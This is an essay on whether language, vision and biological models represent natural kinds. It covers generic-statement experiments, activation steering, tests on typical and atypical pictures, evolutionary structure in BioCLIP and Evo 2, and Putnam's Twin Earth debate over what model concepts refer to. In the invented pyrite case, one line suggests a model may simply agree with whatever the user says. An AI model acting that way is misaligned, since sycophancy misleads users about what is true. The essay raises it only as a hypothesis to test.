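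Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models the same questions. They asked how characteristic each property was of its kind, and explained in the prompt that a property can be characteristic without being common, or the reverse. The most demanding comparison was between characteristic properties that many members of the kind lack, as in "ducks lay eggs", and merely common ones, as in "cars have radios". For some of the models, the table gives the difference between the average ratings of these two types of property, after controlling for each model's own prevalence estimates. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

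| Model | Characteristic minus merely common |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81* |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.41* |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.49* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.10* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41* |

The distinction was significant in seven of the twelve models. It was strongest in the two that reason before answering, Qwen3.8-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the larger Llama model had the lowest score. There were only 12 statements of each type, so the exact figures for individual models may be unreliable.

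In each of the six smallest models, Abassy and colleagues also found an activation direction that corresponded to the model's ratings of how characteristic a property was, with its other ratings held constant. When they added this direction while the model judged whether a generic was acceptable, the model's rating rose by between 0.18 and 1.52 points per unit, where one unit is the typical distance of an activation from the average. Random directions changed the rating by no more than 0.11. The models also rated "overreach" on the same scale, with a high number meaning that a statement claimed too much. Adding the direction for overreach lowered the acceptability ratings in all six models, which is evidence against the possibility that a direction raises ratings simply by making the model choose higher numbers.

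This is causal evidence that information about what is characteristic of a kind affects these models' judgments. But Abassy and colleagues fitted the direction to each model's own ratings, so it would also reproduce the model's mistakes. Representing what is characteristic of a kind is also different from representing which things belong to it. Stripes are characteristic of tigers and part of the tiger stereotype, so a model could judge every generic statement about tigers correctly and still misclassify an albino tiger.

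### Pictures of typical and unusual members

Pictures let researchers ask about a particular animal instead of a species name. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (*Bears, all bears, and some bears*, 2026) used pictures to repeat an experiment on children that the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues published in 2002. Padmanabhan and colleagues first checked whether ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, could recognize what the pictures showed.

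The pictures came from THINGS, the object database that Xu and colleagues used, and covered 1,222 categories with five pictures each. For each picture, the models answered four yes-or-no questions, one about whether it showed the right category and three about whether it showed a wrong one. One wrong category was chosen for its similarity to the right one, one came from the same broader group, and one was random. Each figure below is the percentage of categories for which a model gave the correct answer on all five pictures. For the last column, all 20 answers had to be correct.

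| Model | Right category | Random | Same group | Similar | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97.5 | 78.0 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 15.0 |
| SmolVLM | 80.1 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 58.0 | 37.8 |
| Molmo 7B | 85.0 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 71.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 93.3 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 66.2 |

LLaVA-1.5's results show why the test needs lookalikes. The model had one of the best scores for recognizing what was in the picture, but it also often said yes when asked whether the picture showed something else. For all ten models, similar categories were the hardest of the three wrong ones to reject. The scoring is strict, however, because a model has to be right about all five pictures. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right about 95 percent of individual pictures would get all five right only about 77 percent of the time.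 Some of the similar categories were also not very similar. One question, for example, asks about a cougar when the picture shows an aardvark. Closer lookalikes would probably have caused more mistakes.

In Gelman's experiment, someone hears that all bears, bears, or some bears have an unfamiliar property, then sees a picture of a bear and says whether it has the property too. Adults and children as young as four are most willing to say yes after "all bears", less after the generic "bears", and least after "some bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues ran this experiment only on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the two models that also passed a pretest on the meanings of "all" and "some". Both reproduced the human order, whether given a picture or only text about "my bear".

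The researchers then examined the models' activations for the premises alone. To separate meaning from wording, they added "every bear", "a bear" and "certain bears", which mean roughly the same as "all bears", "bears" and "some bears". In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, versions with similar meanings lay close together along the two directions of greatest variation. If the activations reflected only the wording, the six versions should have formed six separate clusters. This suggests that the model represents how broadly a statement applies. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that they didn't test whether changing these activations would change the answers.

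The order of the answers suggests that models treat generic premises, such as "birds are daxable" from Rodriguez and colleagues, as allowing exceptions. The obvious next step is to tell a model that *all* birds are daxable and then show it a penguin. That test needs atypical examples, but Padmanabhan and colleagues used only categories that both models had recognized perfectly, and THINGS was designed to contain typical examples.

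The dataset in *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) covers 171 categories. It has 1,601 pictures of exceptions to generalizations, such as a lioness for "lions have manes" and a three-legged cat for "cats have four legs", and the same number of typical pictures. Frank and Allaway tested eleven open models, the largest with about 12 billion parameters, on two kinds of question. "Do lions have manes?" is about lions in general, so the model should ignore the picture, while "Does this lion have a mane?" is about the animal in the picture.

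The models did worse on the general question when the picture showed a lioness than when it showed a lion with a mane. The correct answer was "yes" both times, so a preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain the difference. The lioness picture was irrelevant to the question, but it evidently interfered with the models' ability to answer it.

On questions about the animal in the picture, most models did worse with exceptions than with typical animals. Frank and Allaway attribute this to the models' general knowledge about the category, which would make it a clear example of a stereotype overriding an instance. A tendency to say "yes" would produce the same drop, even in a model that knew nothing about lions, because the correct answer was "yes" for typical pictures and "no" for exceptions. Naming the exception, as in "Does this lioness have a mane?", hardly helped, which fits a tendency to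 say "yes" better than a stereotype of lions. Frank and Allaway instead suggest that models know less about the exceptions and that many exceptions have names containing the category's name, such as "tripod cat". Four models did better with exceptions, which a tendency to say "no" could explain. Frank and Allaway speculate that these models treated the question as a hint that something about the animal was unusual.

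They also estimated how much the picture contributed to one small model's answers. It contributed slightly more to answers about the pictured animal than to answers to general questions, so the model distinguished between the two kinds of question only a little. An activation recorded for "lions" in such a model may therefore contain information about the lioness in the picture as well as about lions in general.

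VISaGE doesn't include the question "Is this a lion?" Adding it would provide the atypical members missing from Padmanabhan and colleagues' recognition test, and the two sets of pictures together would nearly cover all four cells.

### Descent and resemblance in biological models

Some models learn from photographs of organisms or from their DNA. Biologists can use evolutionary trees to check whether closely related species are also close together in a model's activations. But close relatives usually look alike, so a model that had learned only appearances would pass much of this test.

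*BioCLIP* (2023) describes a version of the image model CLIP trained on photographs of organisms and their taxonomic names. Both models separate the major groups of animals in two-dimensional plots of their embeddings, but only BioCLIP separates the finer groups. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a successor, attributes the separation between species to the taxonomic labels in the training data.

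BioCLIP 2 also learned distinctions that its labels don't seem to have required. Males and females of the same species form separate groups, and the difference between them is smaller along the directions that separate species. A representation of species should behave this way, because a drab female bird belongs to the same species as a colourful male. But the training labels already grouped males and females of a species together, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognize a female's species if it had seen only males.

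Models seem to reproduce more of the evolutionary tree when their training supplies more of it. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) compares three ways of specifying which species an image generator should draw. When each species had its own unrelated label, distances between the labels' embeddings did not match evolutionary distances at all. Scientific names worked better because related species often share a genus name, but they did not show which genera are related. Only embeddings built from the tree matched it closely.

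A match with the evolutionary tree also doesn't rule out that the model groups species by how they look. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) compares a model's distances with both evolutionary distances and differences in body form. That is the right comparison, but the measure of body form was partly based on the tree, and the two measures group the species similarly.

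*Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the statistic $K$ to study an image network's embeddings of birds. $K$ is 1 when related species are as similar as they would be if their traits had drifted randomly along the evolutionary tree. The embeddings' $K$ was below 1, but related species were still more alike than chance would predict. The paper concludes that the network recovered real evolutionary structure and can distinguish inherited similarity from convergent evolution, in which unrelated species come to look alike. The first conclusion is reasonable if it means that birds' appearance contains traces of their ancestry. The second needs more evidence than an overall $K$, because a network that compared only appearances would also place most relatives close together.

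Falcons would make a better test because they look like hawks but are more closely related to parrots. If a model placed falcons nearer to parrots than to hawks, its grouping would reflect descent rather than resemblance. Failure might be due to the data rather than the model, though, since a photograph of a falcon may contain little evidence of its relationship to parrots.

DNA is a much more direct record of ancestry. Evo 2 is a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. It was trained on DNA from over 100,000 species, according to *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* (Cowing, 2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for the evolutionary tree in the model's activations, using more than 2,400 species of bacteria (*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, 2025).

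If two species have nearly identical genes, a model will produce similar activations for those genes even if it has learned nothing about ancestry. Goodfire therefore sampled DNA from random places in each genome, so it rarely compared the same gene across species. It averaged the activations from one layer to get a single point for each species, linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours, and measured the shortest route between species through these links. The lengths of these routes correlated with evolutionary distance.

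Goodfire also trained a projection onto ten dimensions to make distances match the tree as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.98, which is weak evidence on its own because the projection was trained to produce that match. The correlation of about 0.9 for whole branches left out of training is more informative.

The random sampling doesn't remove every kind of resemblance. Bacteria differ in the composition of their DNA, such as how often the letters G and C occur, and relatives tend to have similar compositions. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters predicted a species' position in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent the composition of a genome, and the evolutionary tree may appear only because composition mostly follows descent.

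One way to check would be to control for style, much as Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence. Let $r_{MT}$ be the correlation between the model's distances and the tree's, $r_{MS}$ the correlation between the model's distances and differences in style, and $r_{TS}$ the correlation between the tree and style. The partial correlation is what remains of the link between the model and the tree when style is held constant:

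$$r_{MT\cdot S}=\frac{r_{MT}-r_{MS}\,r_{TS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{TS}^2)}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that $r_{MT}$ and $r_{MS}$ are both 0.9. If $r_{TS}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.69, and the model probably has information about descent beyond style. If $r_{TS}$ is 0.95, the partial correlation falls to 0.33, and the same 0.9 correlation with the tree is weaker evidence that the model has such information.

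A four-cell version of the test would look for unrelated bacteria with similar DNA styles and close relatives with different ones. The closest example in Goodfire's data is the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes. The model's distances stopped tracking those on the evolutionary tree at the largest evolutionary distances, nearly all of which involved this order. The model may have misplaced these species because their DNA is unusual, but Goodfire suggests that its nearest-neighbour network may have represented them poorly.

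Other work suggests that predicting sequences doesn't automatically teach a model about ancestry. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein sequence models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, though they fill in missing parts of a sequence well. The paper's own model, trained on 3,000 trees, did better. These findings are compatible with Goodfire's result, because a single protein contains much less information about a genome's style than thousands of letters from many parts of the genome. But they make style a more plausible explanation for what Evo 2 learned.

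### When membership is disputed

All these tests need a correct answer about what belongs to a kind, and biologists don't always agree on one. They define species in several ways, including by ability to interbreed and by ancestry. Polar bears and brown bears can have fertile offspring together, but biologists usually count them as two species. Bacteria don't breed in this sense, and they sometimes acquire genes from distant relatives. The tree Goodfire used is based on 120 genes, and other genes may have different histories.

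Larger groups can be disputed too. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. If "fish" means everything descended from the last common ancestor of trout and lungfish, cows and whales are fish. Defining fish as animals with gills and fins that live in water excludes cows and whales, but the resulting group is not a complete branch of the evolutionary tree. Jade has a similar problem because the word covers two minerals.

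None of this affects the clear cases. A penguin is a bird and a bat isn't, by ancestry, anatomy or expert usage, and most items in a four-cell test for birds would be equally clear. Researchers can leave out Archaeopteryx, the feathered fossil with teeth and a long bony tail, and still use penguins. Even jade has clear non-members, such as serpentine, which dealers sometimes sell as "new jade" although it is neither of the two minerals.

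Disputed cases can still help show which criterion an internal state follows. Everyday usage and scientific classification differ for each of these pairs.

| Pair | Do they belong together in everyday usage? | Do they belong together by descent or chemistry? |
|---|---|---|
| Trout and lungfish | Yes, as fish | Only in a group that includes cows |
| Hawk and falcon | Yes, as birds of prey | Only in a group that includes parrots |
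| Jadeite and nephrite | Yes, as jade | No |

A state that responds to both jadeite and nephrite follows the ordinary use of the word "jade", while one that responds only to jadeite follows a single mineral. Both are legitimate, but a state that also responds to serpentine seems to follow the stone's appearance. The researcher should decide what counts as membership before seeing the results, because otherwise she could find a criterion to fit almost any pattern of responses.

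## Whether internal evidence can settle what a concept refers to

If a state responds to serpentine, whether that is a mistake depends on what the state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls an account of what determines this a theory of content. Such a theory would explain why a state represents cats and not "cat-shaped things". The paper distinguishes the vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, what it represents. Probes, sparse features and interventions can find vehicles, but a vehicle's content may depend on things outside the model.

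### Twin Earth

Putnam argued in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that two traditional assumptions about meaning can't both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Together, they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

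In his 1975 essay, Putnam restricts "psychological state" to states that don't require anything to exist besides the person who has them. Being jealous of someone doesn't count, because the other person has to exist too. A network's activations fit the restriction, since one can list their values without mentioning anything outside the computer.

Putnam then imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, down to having English speakers. But the liquid in its lakes and rain has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H2O. Nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing on both planets. After a chemical analysis, they would report that on Twin Earth it means XYZ.

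In 1750, nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar, who lived on Earth, and his exact double on Twin Earth had the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless referred only to H2O, and his double's only to XYZ, although scientists would not discover the difference for about fifty years.

He bases this on how people explain such words. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", they mean roughly that water is whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around here call "water". (The explanation doesn't apply if the glass turns out to contain gin.) Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. So if Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, even though nobody alive at the time could have corrected him.

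One could reply that in 1750 the word "water" covered both liquids and that chemists later narrowed it. Malt found that adults don't classify liquids by H2O content alone, which gives this reply some support in the case of water. Still, Putnam's general conclusion has been very influential. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

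### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam's water example assumes that nobody knows what water is made of, but his next example doesn't rely on universal ignorance. In it, only metallurgists can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. On Twin Earth, pans are made of molybdenum, and the two metals' names are switched. A metallurgist from either planet would soon notice the difference. But a cook from each planet could be in exactly the same psychological state when saying "aluminium", and they would still be talking about different metals.

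In a real-life example, Putnam had the same concept for elms and beeches, but if he had pointed at a beech and said "that's an elm", he would have said something false. Putnam argues that a subtle difference between his two concepts couldn't explain this. He imagines a double, identical to him molecule for molecule, on a planet where the words "elm" and "beech" are switched. The double means beech when he says "elm", even though his brain is the same as Putnam's.

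Putnam thinks a division of linguistic labour explains it. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test whether a ring is really gold. Anyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most people can leave the testing to the experts. The community as a whole therefore has a way of recognizing gold that most of its members lack. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate, whereas philosophers had thought of words as tools like hammers, which one person can use. Some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts in this way, and "water" began to only after the rise of chemistry.

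### Why a probe could not tell the twins apart

Suppose that a language model on Earth has an exact copy on Twin Earth, and both read the same sentence about water. Their activations, $h_E$ and $h_T$, are the same list of numbers. For any probe $g$, any intervention $a$, and the rest of the network $F$,

$$h_E=h_T\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h_E)=g(h_T)\ \text{ and }\ F(a(h_E))=F(a(h_T))$$

The same is true of cosine similarities, sparse features and interchange interventions, because each is a calculation on the activations and weights. If the two models' words refer to different liquids, no such method can detect it.

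A probe's accuracy can't settle what a concept refers to, because it depends on labels from outside the model. Suppose a "water" probe classifies 95 of 100 descriptions of lake water as water. It gets 95 right on Earth, where H2O is labeled as water, and also on Twin Earth, where XYZ is. If a researcher visiting from Earth relabels the Twin Earth lakes as "not water", the same probe gets 95 wrong, only because the researcher has changed what counts as water.

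The libraries of 1750 would contain the same text on Earth and Twin Earth, so training on them in the same way would produce the same weights. Today's libraries would differ, because Twin Earth's chemistry textbooks would print a different formula for "water". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a more extreme case, in which a community writes English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that if the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model would learn exactly the same weights from it. That is true, but such text is hard to imagine. If "gold" meant cheese in English*, its speakers would have little reason to write "gold conducts electricity". Putnam's case is more believable because XYZ behaves like water, which gives people reason to write the same sentences.

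Twin Earth gives no reason to expect that a real model's state for gold will also respond to pyrite. Gold and pyrite both exist on Earth, and people write different things about them, so a model can learn to represent them differently.

### A model that calls pyrite "gold"

An invented case makes it easier to compare the main positions on whether a model's words refer. A user describes a glittering yellow lump, and a model says it is gold. The user then reports that a chemical test found iron and sulphur but no gold. The model accepts this and says the lump must be pyrite. Did its word "gold" refer to gold all along, to shiny yellow metal, or to nothing?

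### Reference through a history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, address the objection that models can't refer to anything because they only receive strings of symbols. They compare two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it.

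Suppose Luke has just heard of Peano from a one-sentence article that makes the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is false and actually describes Gödel. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If reference requires so little knowledge, a model's lack of experience with mathematicians, or with gold, doesn't prevent it from referring to them. The strings it trains on have histories that connect them to things, even if the model has no access to those histories.

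On this view, the model in the pyrite case said something false about gold, just as Luke did about Peano, and would have done so even if it had rejected the assay. But this depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant community of speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does. They also consider only whether the model's words refer, not the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

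Their closing example is less persuasive than the one about Luke. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would agree that his words refer. But that may be because Izzy, as a human being, has desires and intentions, which critics deny that models have.

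*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) starts from a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, which gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in causal history and argue that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

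By this principle, "gold" in the pyrite case refers to gold if most of what the model learned under that word came from gold, regardless of the assay. The word could refer to something else in another model. If an image model were trained on photographs labelled "gold" and 80 percent of them showed pyrite, the dominant source would be pyrite. An audit of the photographs would reveal this, but the model's activations alone might not.

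### The objection from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for the animal. The object is really a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that kind of bat. Most people would say her statement is false, so her intention evidently determined what "bat" meant.

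Mandelkern and Linzen accept that people can refer to things they know little about, but they deny that exposure to a word is enough. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who pointed out that someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. On Kripke's view, to refer to the emperor, a speaker must intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary. They think it could be implicit, as it is in young children, and leave open whether models have it.

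Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a language model's answers don't mean anything. On their view, the model in the pyrite case was therefore not wrong about the lump, and it didn't correct itself either. Users give the answers an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. Even if they are right, interpretability researchers can still score the answers by their ersatz meaning, which is the same as their ordinary meaning.

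Their evidence that models lack intentions is weaker than their argument that intentions are needed. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true of the static embedding but not of later layers, where activations depend on the surrounding words. They also point out that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and conclude that it cannot know that its data are language. But a network trained on text has different weights from one trained on proteins, and we can't infer what those weights encode from the shared design.

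They define implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to the things represented and vary systematically with them, and implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. Researchers can use probes and interventions to look for both. If a model had separate states for the two kinds of bat, and swapping one for the other changed what it went on to write, that would be some evidence against their claim. They could reply that the states distinguish only two patterns of text, and finding identical states in a model of English* would be consistent with that reply.

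### Meaning as a web of relations

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing can exist. They can also imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that fly the letter to its destination. These stamps all share a role in relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts.

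On this view, researchers can't tell what a model's words mean from its architecture, training data or training objective. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, so this is the position on which interpretability has the most to contribute. In the pyrite case, "gold" would have much of its human meaning if the model's state for it were suitably connected to jewellery, money, metals and chemical tests. Accepting the assay is part of the concept's role, because people also let chemistry override colour. A model that kept calling the lump gold despite the assay would have a concept closer to "shiny yellow metal".

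In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, Oscar and his double make all the same inferences about "water", so inferences alone can't determine which liquid each is talking about. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts, presumably including gold, and not for others. But they say that people revised what "water" referred to when they discovered its composition, whereas Putnam says that people discovered what it had referred to all along.

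Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same structure can fit many subject matters. The table of 1s and 0s that defines the word "and" also describes an electrical switch, with 1 for high voltage and 0 for low. The objection is weaker for a large web of concepts, since few other subjects would match everything people write about gold, but Twin Earth shows that a single other match is enough to leave the reference unsettled. Piantadosi and Hill themselves cite a 2021 study by Patel and Pavlick, in which language models could align their concepts with the world after a few examples of how the two connect. This suggests that the models already had most of the right relations, but also that the examples supplied something the relations lacked.

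### How inherited reference guides a model

Even if a model's words inherit their reference from human use, that doesn't explain how the model uses them appropriately. Rhee (2026) addresses this in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. We can't inspect the image in someone's mind when they say "Paris", so we judge that they are referring to Paris by what they can do, such as distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it, and accept corrections. Rhee calls the organized set of such abilities a referential profile. He argues that training turns traces of these human practices into numerical relations, and that context selects the relevant ones.

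On Rhee's account, the pyrite case is mixed. The model fails to distinguish gold from a lookalike, but it accepts a correction and gives the right alternative. If it could also explain why the assay matters and apply the lesson to the next lump, it would fit more of the profile.

Rhee also uses interpretability as evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found a sparse feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model kept steering its answers towards the bridge. Rhee concludes that the model has a derivative form of reference, different from the human kind.

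The experiment shows that the model had organized information about the bridge into a feature that affects its output. The feature is better evidence of how the model uses a name than of what the name refers to, because amplifying the same feature in an identical model on Twin Earth would have the same effect, even if that model's training text were about a different bridge. The link to the bridge in San Francisco has to come from the history of the text, and Rhee agrees that human practice is the source of any reference the model has.

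### Referring and recognizing

The ring wearer in Putnam's example can refer to gold without being able to recognize it. Conversely, an instrument that measures X-rays from a sample can identify gold very reliably but has no word for it. A model's failure to recognize gold therefore doesn't show that its word "gold" refers to something else. Calling pyrite "gold", for example, is a mistake only if the word refers to gold.

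Interpretability methods bear mainly on recognition. In the pyrite case, they could help to show whether the model represented the lump's brittleness, and whether it used that information or relied on the yellow glitter. They could also help to explain why it changed its answer, which might have happened for at least three reasons:

- It treats chemical composition as decisive for whether something is gold.
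- It has learned that "iron and sulphur" often appears with "pyrite".
- It tends to agree with whatever the user says.

A researcher could begin by changing the prompt. If the model also changes its answer when a neighbour glances at the lump and says it isn't gold, it may simply be repeating whatever the prompt claims. If it calls a dull brown powder "gold" after an assay finds only gold, the association between "iron and sulphur" and "pyrite" can't explain that answer. The researcher could then run an interchange intervention between two prompts that describe the same lump but report different assay results. If copying only the internal state for the assay result from one prompt to the other changes the model's answer, the model is using that information.

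Accepting an assay is still not quite deference in Putnam's sense, because a chemist who understands what the assay measures would accept it too. Putnam deferred to botanists about elms because he meant by "elm" whatever they meant, without knowing how they identify one. A closer test would have a botanist and a passer-by each name a tree without giving reasons. A model that followed only the botanist would be treating expertise as relevant to what counts as an elm. That wouldn't establish that its word refers to elms, but it would be some evidence of the implicit intention that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

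### What each side would accept as evidence

An externalist about reference and an internalist about meaning, such as a conceptual role theorist, could agree on every measurement of a model and still draw different conclusions.

| Finding | Externalist | Internalist |
|---|---|---|
| The uses of "gold" in the training text trace back to samples of gold | Direct evidence that the word refers to gold | Matters only through its effect on the model's internal states |
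| A state separates gold from pyrite in a four-cell test | Evidence that the model can recognize gold | Evidence about one part of the concept's role |
| Swapping the assay result changes the answer | Evidence of how the model uses the word, and perhaps of an intention to defer | Evidence that chemistry is part of the concept |
| Two models have identical weights but different histories | Their words may refer to different things | Their concepts have the same meaning |

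In the last row, they disagree outright about what "meaning" should include. No experiment on the two models could settle this, because every internal measurement would come out the same.

For the other rows, a researcher doesn't need to choose between externalism and internalism. She can state that "gold" in her labels means the element with 79 protons, then report how well an internal state matches that standard. An externalist can read her result as a measure of how well the model recognizes what its word refers to, while an internalist can read it as a comparison between the model's concept and a chemist's.
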